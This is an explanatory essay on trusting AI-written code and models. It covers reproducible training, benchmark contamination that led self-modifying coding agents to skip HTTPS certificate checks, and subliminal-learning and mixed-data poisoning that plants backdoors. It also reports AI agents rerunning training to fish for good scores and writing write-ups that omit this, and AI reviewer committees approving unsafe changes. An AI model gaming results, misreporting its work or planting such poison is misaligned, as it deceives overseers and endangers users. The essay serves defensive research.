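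Even a perfect record of this kind only identifies the generator. Sigstore's warning about human signers applies here too, since knowing that model M wrote a login page does not show whether M writes safe login pages or has a backdoor. Finding that out takes separate evidence about M, but without the record, nobody would know which model's evidence to check.

### What the records are good for

A signed record reduces the number of parties that users have to trust. Without one, Dana is exposed to anyone who can upload a file under Lantern's name. With a record and a sensible policy, she depends on Lantern's developers, the build service and the signing system. Attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of Axios, another JavaScript library, by hand. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* points out that those versions lacked the build record that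 genuine releases had, so a simple check would have stopped them.

Records also make recall possible. In the NixOS experiment by Malka and colleagues, an accurate record would have listed clean source code and an ordinary-looking copy of strip, so it would not have exposed the attack. But if someone later discovered that this copy was bad, they could use the records to find every package it had processed. Similarly, suppose a company learns that one version of a coding model tends to write weak password checks. If its records show that this version wrote 400 of the company's 9,000 recent changes, reviewers can start with those 400.

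Recalling bad software is much less precise without detailed records. SolarWinds (2021) announced that it would revoke the certificate it had used to sign the affected versions of Orion. Revoking a certificate can also invalidate sound software signed with it. With a record of each build, a company can withdraw only the bad builds.

A signature makes it hard for a maker to deny having released a file. According to SLSA, this should deter people who could lose their jobs or face prosecution. That seems reasonable for employees, but much less so for a foreign intelligence service. The wrong person can also appear responsible at first. The malicious Red Hat code, for example, came from the account of an employee who was a victim of the attack.

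## When the generator is a language model

A signed record can show which model wrote a program, but users still have to decide how far to trust that model. The checks that work on compilers help less with language models, which mostly lack the properties those checks depend on.

### A compiler and a model compared

| What a checker needs | Compiler | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| A specification of correct output | The language's definition says, with some gaps, what each program must do when it runs | A request in English allows many acceptable answers and rarely says which ones are wrong |
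| Readable source | Programmers can read the compiler's source code and correct a faulty line | The training data and training program do not state the rules that the model ends up following |
| Repeatable output | The same source, tools and settings usually give the same binary, once developers remove causes such as timestamps | The same prompt often gives different answers, partly by design and partly because of rounding |
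| Cost of rebuilding | Usually minutes or hours on one computer | About a month on 48 specialized processors for one small model, and far more for a leading one |
| Independent versions | Separate teams have written compilers for the same language, and diverse double-compiling compares results bit for bit | Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and comparisons between them are approximate |

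The missing specification is probably the most serious of these gaps. If a C program adds two numbers and the compiled binary subtracts them, the compiler is wrong, whoever made it. No document specifies in comparable detail what a language model should produce when asked to "write a login page", so a checker may be unable to tell whether an odd program is a mistake, an attack or a matter of taste. Cheaper computing and better software could narrow some of the other gaps, but they would not provide the missing specification.

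### Weights without source code

Free-software licenses assume that a known process turned the source code into the binary. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that this assumption fails for language models. A model's weights depend on the training program, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools and the hardware. If a developer releases only some of these, outsiders cannot check that the published weights came from the published process.

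The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in 2024, requires enough information to build a "substantially equivalent" model. This information helps researchers but is little help in finding a backdoor. Two training runs that nobody has tampered with produce different weights even if they differ only in rounding, so an attacker's changes would not stand out.

In one respect, a model's weights are harder to audit than a binary whose source code is lost. If the source turned up, a programmer could read it to learn what the binary does. Nobody could read all of a model's training documents, and even reading them wouldn't show whether the model puts backdoors in login pages. Hatta concludes that the only available audit is procedural, which means confirming that the claimed inputs produce the claimed model.

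### Repeating an answer

Such an audit needs computations that give the same result every time, and rounding can prevent this. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order of addition varies with the hardware, the software and the number of requests the processor is handling. A tiny difference can change which word the model chooses, and the two answers then diverge. *LLM-42* (2026) describes this as a common problem for users, who can get different outputs from the same model, prompt and settings.

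The variation is less random than it looks. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that standard software on several types of NVIDIA processor produced identical bits whenever the processor type, software versions, number format and division of work among processors stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. In normal service, the main thing that changes from moment to moment is the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, which can be recorded as one extra number.

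With those facts on record, someone else can rerun a claimed computation and get a pass or fail. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the processors' rounding on an ordinary computer. Everyday services can't yet be checked this way. *Vosti* (2026) reports tests of the "deterministic" modes in two widely used programs for running models. On one model, three of the four configurations matched in every test, but the fourth matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading a text all at once and producing it a fragment at a time.

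If rerunning a model produces the same answer, that confirms the answer came from particular weights and a particular prompt. This check would expose a provider who had substituted a cheaper model, but it can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because the rerun would reproduce the backdoor's effects too.

### Repeating the training

An auditor has to repeat the training to learn where a model's weights came from. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn made this possible for one small model. Gensyn fixed the order of every sum and every batch of data, so that each training step gives the same bits on an NVIDIA processor, an Apple chip or an ordinary PC. It also published the data, a copy of the weights for every hundredth step, and a hash for each step. An auditor can rerun one step at home and compare hashes, and many auditors together can cover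 the whole run.

The model has 1.6 billion weights, and training it took 29.5 days on 48 processors. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducibility made the run about five times as expensive as it would have been with ordinary, well-optimized software. Partly for that reason, they trained on much less text than the makers of a comparable model, and their model scores worse on standard tests.

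A complete audit would expose a batch of undisclosed data, because auditors could not reproduce the training step that used it. A partial audit might miss it, since auditors who check a random half of the steps have a 50% chance of finding a single step that an attacker tampered with. Auditors also run the same proprietary Gensyn library as the original training, so they depend on it much as rebuilders depend on a compiler they all share.

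*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a way to verify training that takes less computation. The trainer's computer records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every step and replays a random sample of steps as a check. This slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%. The guarantee is probabilistic, and it assumes that the trainer cannot forge the output of a recording program whose workings have been deliberately scrambled. Full cryptographic proofs of training would require less trust, but *OVIG* (2026) judges them still too computationally demanding for routine use on large models.

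At best, these methods tie a model's weights to a declared recipe, as a reproducible build does for a binary. With a compiler, a reader can then check the source code for anything harmful, but a model's recipe includes hundreds of billions of words of training text, too many to check the same way. A match therefore gives less assurance that the model contains nothing harmful.

### Contaminated benchmarks for agents that rewrite themselves

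Thompson's backdoor survived because each compiler compiled the next one. Some coding agents now write their own successors, and *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tests whether an attacker could corrupt such a line of agents from outside.

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, called a harness, that gives the model instructions and tools. In the three agents studied, the model's weights never change. The agent attempts a benchmark, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. It then reviews the record of its attempt, proposes a change to its own instructions or tools, and makes it. The new version attempts the benchmark again, and the process mostly builds on versions that score well.

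The attacker controls only the benchmark, including its tests. The model and the first version of the agent are uncompromised. The attacker might publish a new benchmark or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one.

The main experiment used a common security check. When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, it normally verifies a certificate that confirms the site's identity. A program that skips this step can connect to an impostor without detecting it. Roesner and Kohno wrote five tasks that asked for code to fetch a web page, but no recognized authority had signed the test servers' certificates, so only code that skipped the check could pass the tests. Programmers sometimes have good reason to skip it on internal servers, so the tasks look innocent. A clean version of the benchmark differed only in that its servers had trusted certificates.

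After several rounds of self-modification, every agent solved ten new tasks three times each. The tasks involved ordinary public sites with valid certificates, and nothing in them called for skipping the certificate check. The table shows how many of each agent's 30 solutions skipped it anyway. Where an entry has two numbers, they come from two separate runs.

| Agent | Model | After the contaminated benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
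|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | Not reported |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | Not reported |
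| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

The flaw also spread to larger programs in which fetching data was incidental, such as one that looks up a city's coordinates. The contaminated agents skipped the check in 13 to 15 of 15 solutions when the task mentioned HTTPS, and in 10 to 15 of 15 when the only hint was the web address.

The attack did not always work. In one run, gpt-oss-120b produced a tool that wrote unsafe code by default, but the agent never used it. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine, Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that looked for a proper certificate or skipped the check only on request, yet the same model failed completely under the other two agents. The harness seems to matter a good deal, though this was not a controlled comparison. Roesner and Kohno also tried four other kinds of flaw at the start, including a deliberate backdoor that returned sensitive data on a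 keyword. The backdoor mostly failed because the models treated it as a quirk of one data source, not as a general way to write code. A bad habit that programmers already have was much easier to plant. Two later benchmarks targeted other familiar shortcuts and worked in part.

### The altered prompt and the approving committee

The results for the Darwin Gödel Machine depend on a changed prompt. Its standard prompt tells the agent to look for general improvements rather than fixes to particular tasks, and with that prompt no tool for writing unsafe code ever appeared. Roesner and Kohno changed the prompt to encourage tools that produce reusable pieces of code, which they did not have to do for the other two agents. They therefore did not break the Darwin Gödel Machine as released, and they acknowledge that a real attacker in their scenario could not change the prompt. The standard prompt's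 protection was probably accidental, since the makers wanted to keep the agent from tailoring itself to its benchmark and were not thinking about security.

As a safeguard, SICA requires a committee of three reviewers, all language models with different instructions, to consider each proposed change. In the Qwen runs, the reviewers endorsed making the unsafe behavior "universal and unconditional" and objected only to complexity and a lack of testing. In the Sonnet run, the part of the agent that proposes changes described the behavior as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. The committee replied with a request to simplify the guidance, and the unsafe instruction stayed.

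Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, told to veto security problems. It approved the first change, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half of the resulting solutions were unsafe. It rejected a later change, and all the solutions after that were safe. This is weak evidence for AI review as a defense, but it suggests that a reviewer should not weigh security against the score.

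### Whether the contamination lasts

Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated version of each agent and continued the self-modification with other benchmarks. After more rounds on the clean benchmark, the agents still wrote unsafe code in 28, 30 and 30 of 30 solutions. A general security benchmark with an added task about certificates did no better, with 27, 30 and 30. Only a benchmark they designed around this flaw made a difference, reducing the counts to 8, 0 and 0. Even then, only one of the three agents deleted the bad instruction, while the others kept it in some form.

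The flaw persists as the backdoor did in Thompson's attack, but for a different reason. Thompson's compiler recognized its own source code and put the backdoor back every time. Here, each version inherits the instructions of the one before, so the flaw carries over without being reinserted. Code that skips the certificate check still works on an honest server, so an ordinary benchmark gives the agent no reason to remove the flaw.

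Thompson's attack was also deterministic. Once the binary was in place, it acted whenever it compiled the right source code. The new attack depends on the model, the harness and the flaw, and the attacker controls only the flaw. But the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. The contamination is much easier to find than Thompson's, because it consists of plain English instructions or a few lines of Python. Anyone who opened the agent's files could see it, and an ordinary security scanner would flag the code. Roesner and Kohno used benchmarks that contained only poisoned tasks, and they leave open whether a few among hundreds of clean ones would have the same effect.

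### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Contamination in a model's weights is harder to find, and it can get there through data that also looks clean. Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the main study of an odd side effect of this practice called *subliminal learning*.

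The usual experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They take a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, and train it further on those lists. This is the student.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

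The student said "owl" 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher with no such instruction had no comparable effect.

Worse traits can also pass from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, and used it as the teacher. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. Training on the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions with no sign of malice.

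The effect appeared only when the student started from the same weights as the teacher, or from a model that behaves almost identically. Of the pairs of different models tested, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and outside reports suggest that these two started from the same initial weights.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to explain the condition. The idea is easiest to follow when the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the small change to the weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table that gives, for the training data, how much each output moves when each weight moves. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and the student's first small step is in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

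**Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²**

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher's trait or, in rare cases, not at all. This result doesn't depend on what the data are about, but it requires both models to have the same starting weights, since otherwise Δ and J would describe different systems. The theorem covers only one small step, so it can't be used to predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps.

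### Disputes over the cause and the scope

Researchers disagree about what carries the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that an instruction such as "you love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a nearly constant direction, which they call a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why the trait seldom passes from one model to a different one.

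Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found this pattern only when they had created the teacher with a steering vector. When the teacher had received a written instruction instead, its students took on the preference without showing the matching direction. The two teams mostly used different models and measured the direction differently, which may explain part of the conflict.

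Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights that teacher and student share, and the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. They conclude that the signal travels through accidental connections in the weights, not through meaningful associations such as cats having nine lives. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up similar traits along with the teacher's, which purely accidental connections do not easily explain.

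A stronger objection is that the effect may not matter outside these experiments. Many researchers fine-tune models with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when all the weights were trained. The effect also weakened when the opening instruction used in training was changed or removed. A student that had learned to prefer wolves named them 50% of the time with the same instruction, 20% with a different one and 13% with none. The untrained model named them 9% of the time.

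Blank and colleagues also found that the trait was passed on only with LoRA. This is good evidence that the effect is less general than the first reports implied, but "artifact" is probably too strong. The theorem does not mention LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier. Another team has since seen it when training all the weights of a language model, though the trait usually faded as training went on. Nief and colleagues tested only models with public weights, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results for GPT-4.1 remain unexplained.

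The effect may not be limited to models with a shared starting point either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered many subjects. Other researchers have passed on backdoors and abilities, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), so the effect extends beyond favorite animals.

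### Poisoned data that works only after mixing

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect without LoRA. The team found poisoned data that did almost nothing by itself but produced a backdoor once they added clean data.

In one experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A new student trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. Extra training on the teacher's lists alone did not have this effect.

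In another experiment, on harmful behavior, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on simple tasks under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. Each training set had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, the student tested under the grading-script instruction gave harmful answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only a fifth were poisoned, the figure rose to 15.7%. A similar instruction that the student had never seen, and that did not describe cheating, produced a smaller effect, with a rate of 9.5% compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. Under the ordinary instruction the rate was only 4.5%, so a routine safety test would have missed the change.

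Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast explains this. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to credit the task, which makes up most of each example, and the link then has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. They express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the trait that the student shows when it meets the trigger:

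**L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qK))**

P is the number of poisoned examples, K is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data, about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, and still about 3% if the added examples are unrelated. These constants are illustrative, not measured, so the match with the German experiment shows only that the explanation is plausible. The formula also fails to predict that enough poisoned data sometimes works without clean data, as it did in one of the models.

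The experiments used small models and poison built for the purpose, and nobody has tested the effect when training a large model from scratch. When general instruction data replaced the matching clean examples, the result was weaker in the cheating experiment (9.7%), and there was no effect in the German one.

### Why the results apply to training data and not to running code

These experiments are a serious problem for anyone who screens training data one example at a time. Even a better reader would find nothing wrong with a list of numbers from a teacher model that prefers owls. When Cloud and colleagues put the lists into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's preferences did not change, so having an AI system read the data may not help either. Whether a list is harmful depends on which model will learn from it and, in Clarke and colleagues' work, on what else is in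 the training set. A developer who tested the poisoned examples alone would see a rise from 4.3% to 6.7% and might well approve them.

Other checks may work better than reading the data. Cloud and colleagues recommend checking where models and data came from. Hadley and Gultepe found traces of the teacher's trait in how the data would change the student's weights, though only for teachers made with steering vectors. When Clarke and colleagues removed the users' names from all the examples, the German backdoor disappeared in all nine tests. Developers could similarly remove tags and templates that reveal an example's source, but nobody has yet shown that this works against a real attack.

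None of this shows that ordinary code has hidden effects when it runs. Cloud and colleagues also passed on preferences through short Python programs, but to a model that trained on them. A computer running the programs would have followed their instructions. If a program written by a model steals passwords, the instructions for stealing them must be in the program or in something it relies on, and a reader has at least a chance of finding them. Splitting the instructions up, as the xz attacker did, makes them harder to find, but someone with all the pieces can still work out how they fit together.

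Subliminal learning matters for code when developers use one model's programs to train the next. Even if reviewers correctly found those programs safe to run, they would not know whether the programs are safe to train on.

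## Why readable output from an untrustworthy model can mislead

Reading a program can mislead even when the only question is whether it is safe to run. Language models tend to write readable code, with sensible names, plenty of comments and a tidy summary, so a reader can easily feel that they understand it. How reliable that feeling is depends on which parts of the text it came from.

### What the computer follows and what the reader follows

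A program's files contain instructions, which determine what happens when the program runs. They also contain many *guides* for readers, including names, comments, documentation, tests, summaries and the division into files. The computer skips comments. It uses names only to tell one thing from another, so changing every "password" to "x17" normally leaves the program's behavior unchanged. Tests run separately and don't affect what the program does.

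| Guide | What a reader usually learns from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a function | What the function is for | Whether its instructions achieve that |
| Comment | What the nearby lines do, and why | Whether they still do it, or ever did |
| Documentation or summary | How the whole program works and which parts matter | Anything the writer left out |
| Tests | That certain behavior works | Everything the tests don't try |
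| Division into files | Where to look for a feature | Whether code elsewhere also affects it |

Legibility is *real* when readers get their beliefs about a program from its instructions, and only *apparent* when they get them from the guides and would believe the same things even if the instructions did something else. Most programs have some of both. Relying on guides is reasonable, since they are usually accurate and nobody could maintain a large program without them.

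### A deletion that keeps the data

Suppose a company asks a model for a website with user accounts, and the program includes this function:

```
def delete_account(user):
    """Permanently erase the user and all their data."""
    user.active = False
    save(user)
```

The text in triple quotation marks is a comment. The two lines below it mark the account as inactive and save that change. The user can no longer log in, but the company still has all their data.

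Anyone who reads these four lines carefully will notice the mismatch, but many readers will never see them, because the rest of the program refers to the function only by name. Someone checking the privacy features will look at the page that handles deletion requests, find the line `delete_account(user)`, and reasonably conclude that it erases the data. If the model also wrote a test that deletes an account and confirms that the user can't log in, the test will pass.

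This can happen without anyone intending it. The model may have written a simple version first and never returned to it. The same two instructions would be acceptable if the function were called `deactivate_account` and had a matching comment.

### Why it matters who wrote the guides

Few people can follow every instruction in a long program, so they read some parts and rely on descriptions of the code for the rest. When a model wrote the program, it usually wrote the descriptions too. In that case, any reason to distrust the code is also a reason to distrust the descriptions. To the extent that a reader's sense of understanding comes from the descriptions, it shows that the model can describe code convincingly, but it is only weak evidence about the code.

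Good documentation used to be somewhat better evidence of good code, because it took a human programmer time to write, and programmers who made that effort had often been careful with the code as well. A model can document a bad program as fluently as a good one. If readers find 95% of sound programs and 90% of harmful ones clear and convincing, then by the detection-rate formula their approval lowers the odds of harm by only about 5%.

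The argument assumes that readers check only a sample of the output, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analyzed 330,343 proposed multi-file changes to 182 GitHub projects. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file received any review comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a twelve-file change has about 60% lower odds of a comment than a file in a two-file change. This evidence is indirect, since a reviewer may read a file and have nothing to say about it. In an experiment, *First Come First Served* (2022) found that developers had 64% lower odds of finding a defect when it was in the last file shown. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so whoever names the files also determines the order in which most people see them.

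The argument also depends on guides affecting what readers believe. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes a study by Avidan and Feitelson, who showed programmers real functions either with their original variable names or with the names replaced by a, b, c and so on. Some of the original names, though presumably chosen to help readers, were so misleading that single letters worked better.

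A review can also direct people's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short programs with planted problems, mostly ones that would make the code harder to maintain. Some developers started from a ChatGPT review, which had found 42% of the problems on average. Developers found a median of half the problems whether or not they had the ChatGPT review. Those who had it mostly looked at the code it flagged, and as a group they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked alone. Current models would find more of the problems, but people would probably still look mostly at the code the review flags.

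The text around code can also sway AI reviewers. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models identical code with different surrounding text. In one comparison, the text described the code's author as either a senior security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. On average, the models' verdicts shifted by 33.2% with the wording of the task, 23.5% with the result of a supposed earlier scan, and 18.4% with the author's reputation. Alarming text made the models more likely to call any code vulnerable, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

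In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) changed the names in programs without changing what the programs did. Misleading names often pulled the models' answers toward what the names suggested. The effect was smaller when a model could work out the answer from nearby code without the name. The evidence on comments is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites one study in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, and others in which comments or similar descriptions did sway them.

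### How often reviewers find planted defects

Programmers have long known that code can look innocent and still misbehave. The Underhanded C Contest, which began in 2005, invited people to write short, readable C programs that secretly did something wrong, preferably in a way that would pass for an honest mistake if someone found it. In 2015, entrants had to write a program that compared radiation readings from nuclear warheads for arms inspectors but reported a false match in some circumstances. The entries show that even small programs can hide such behavior, but they don't measure how often a reviewer would miss it, because the judges knew that every entry had something wrong with it.

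In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge described a problem they called Trojan Source. Text can contain invisible characters that switch between left-to-right languages, such as English, and right-to-left ones, such as Arabic. In source code, these characters could make the lines on the screen differ from what the compiler read. A careful reader could then understand every visible word and still be wrong about what the program did. The problem is fairly easy to deal with once people know about it, because a simple program can search for the characters, and many editors and compilers now warn about them.

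Controlled tests give a better idea of how much reviewers catch, and the results for AI reviewers vary widely. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) found that GitHub's AI reviewer often missed critical flaws in code with known vulnerabilities and commented mainly on minor issues such as style and spelling. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six models short Python and Java programs with a written description of what each should do. The models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. When they also had to explain the fault and propose a repair, 93.1% of their repairs passed the tests, counting only buggy programs they had correctly rejected.

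Between these extremes, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDual*, report that three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 bugs that other AI agents had deliberately planted in real open-source projects. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific code. Of the 47 planted defects that reached them, the reviewers each found between 31 and 46. The one that found 46 also rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. When that reviewer accepts a change, the odds of a planted defect therefore fall to about a twentieth of what they were before the review, compared with about a fiftieth if it had accepted all 69. Most of the objections to those changes pointed to real weaknesses, so its extra objections may still have been useful.

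Newer models account for part of the improvement since 2025, but the kind of defect also matters a great deal. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five Python functions per experiment. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending mainly on whether the code gave any sign of the error. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known points. All five AI reviews included a question about whether the data were in order, but none mentioned the method, and all rated the function correct. The percentages are rough because each experiment used only five functions. But the example shows a limit that better reading would not remove, since nothing in the code indicated which method the users wanted.

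Human reviewers did worse than this in experiments by Braz and colleagues, at least on security flaws, though the two sets of tests are not directly comparable. All these figures come from changes or programs small enough to use in an experiment.

### Write-ups that mislead without a false sentence

A guide can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

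Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models reported better results, though. They had run nearly the same training many times so that chance would sometimes produce a good score. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be about three points above the average.

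The new methods did little, but both write-ups explained in detail how they worked and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. Fable 5 referred to the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but omitted what a reader most needed to know. Checking them line by line might therefore have turned up no errors.

Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. In the records of the models' work, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which counts against pure confusion. Readers got the same wrong impression whatever the cause.

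A research report differs from the comments in a program, and one test with two models can't establish how often this happens. But a coding agent's summary of its own work is similar to these write-ups. "Added account deletion, with passing tests" would truthfully describe the function that keeps all the data. Epoch's researchers could not have found the problems from the write-ups alone. They also had the results and the records of how the models produced them.

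### Expert reading of 100,000 lines

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published an experiment on a much larger scale. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler in about two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines of Rust, could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

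At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one person would need more than eight working weeks to read the compiler once, about four times as long as the agents took to write it. Readers will therefore want to use the agents' guides. There were plenty of these, because each agent began its sessions with no memory of earlier ones and Carlini told the agents to keep extensive notes and documentation for their successors. That later agents used these documents is a modest reason to trust them. A badly wrong description would sometimes have caused an agent to break something, and a test might then have failed. An omission would have been less likely to cause trouble.

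Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the compiler in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He called it a competent textbook implementation and found nothing novel in it. Several design choices looked as if the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than solve the general problem. Lattner inferred that the compiler would handle programs outside its test suite poorly, and its list of reported bugs seemed to confirm this. Reading the code revealed a problem that the 99% pass rate had not.

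Lattner used the guides and praised the design documents, but he also had other ways to judge the compiler. Decades of work on compilers had given him an independent idea of what a good one looks like. The project's full history showed how the code had developed, and the bug reports came from people who had tried the compiler on their own programs.

The question could also be answered by reading only part of the code. A habit of designing for the tests will show up in many places. If it affects 200 of a program's 1,000 parts, someone who reads 20 parts at random has about a 99% chance of seeing it. If only one part contains a backdoor, the same reader has a 2% chance of reading that part and may not recognize the backdoor even then. A partial reading can therefore show what a program is generally like, or that it has a particular fault, but it is much weaker evidence that a fault is absent.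 Lattner's review was not a search for backdoors, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that the compiler has none.

### The objection that code does what it does

An obvious objection is that identical programs behave identically, whoever wrote them. A model has no influence over a program after writing it. Someone who traces every instruction will learn what the program does, even if its comments are misleading, so they don't need to ask about the author.

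This reply is correct, and it refutes the stronger claim, sometimes implied in discussions of AI-written code, that readers can learn nothing from an untrustworthy model's program. Anyone who reads the body of `delete_account` knows that it keeps the data, whether or not the model is trustworthy. But the reply applies only to a reader who follows all the instructions, not to one who follows a tenth of them and infers the rest from the names.

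AI reviewers are making that ideal reader more realistic, because a model can read every line of a program when a person would not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had scientists assess AI-written reviews of research papers, and several were impressed that the AI reviewers had examined the papers' code. One said that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a particular error. If AI reviewers keep doing this, it will become less true that readers check only a sample of the code, and the case against trusting readable code will weaken.

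Even then, someone who knew exactly what a program does could not judge it without also knowing what it should do, as with the interest-rate function. People who rely on an AI reader also have to trust that reader. It may be influenced by the same guides or have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the code, like the committee of models that approved an unsafe instruction in Roesner and Kohno's experiment.

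### Ignoring the guides or writing new ones

If the comments in code can mislead a reader, the reader could delete them before review. This is easy and loses little if the reader can look at them afterwards. It also seems to protect AI reviewers better than a warning does. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study in which separating the code from comments that nobody could verify worked better than telling models to distrust the comments.

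Removing names does much more harm, because it takes away most of the helpful names along with the misleading ones. Shen and colleagues found that models generally understood programs less well as the names became less informative, and people would probably struggle too. A long program in which everything has a name like x17 is barely readable.

Another option is to have a different model write new guides from the instructions alone. For `delete_account`, it might write "marks the user as inactive and saves the record", which is accurate. But *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that without names, a model's summary could describe the code line by line instead of explaining the program's purpose. For 100,000 lines, such a summary would be no easier to read than the code. If the second model sees the original names, it can describe the purpose better, but it may just repeat what they suggest.

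New guides are probably more useful for comparison with the original than as a replacement for it. A reader who sees "permanently erase" in one guide and "marks as inactive" in the other will know which function to open. The comparison reduces 100,000 lines to a list of disagreements, but it will miss mistakes that both models make and cases where the original guide is accurate but incomplete.

### Tests that the model did not write

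Independent tests don't rely on the guides, because they check what the program does when it runs. A tester working from the privacy policy would run `delete_account`, look in the database, and find the data still there. The model's own test passed because it checked only that the user couldn't log in.

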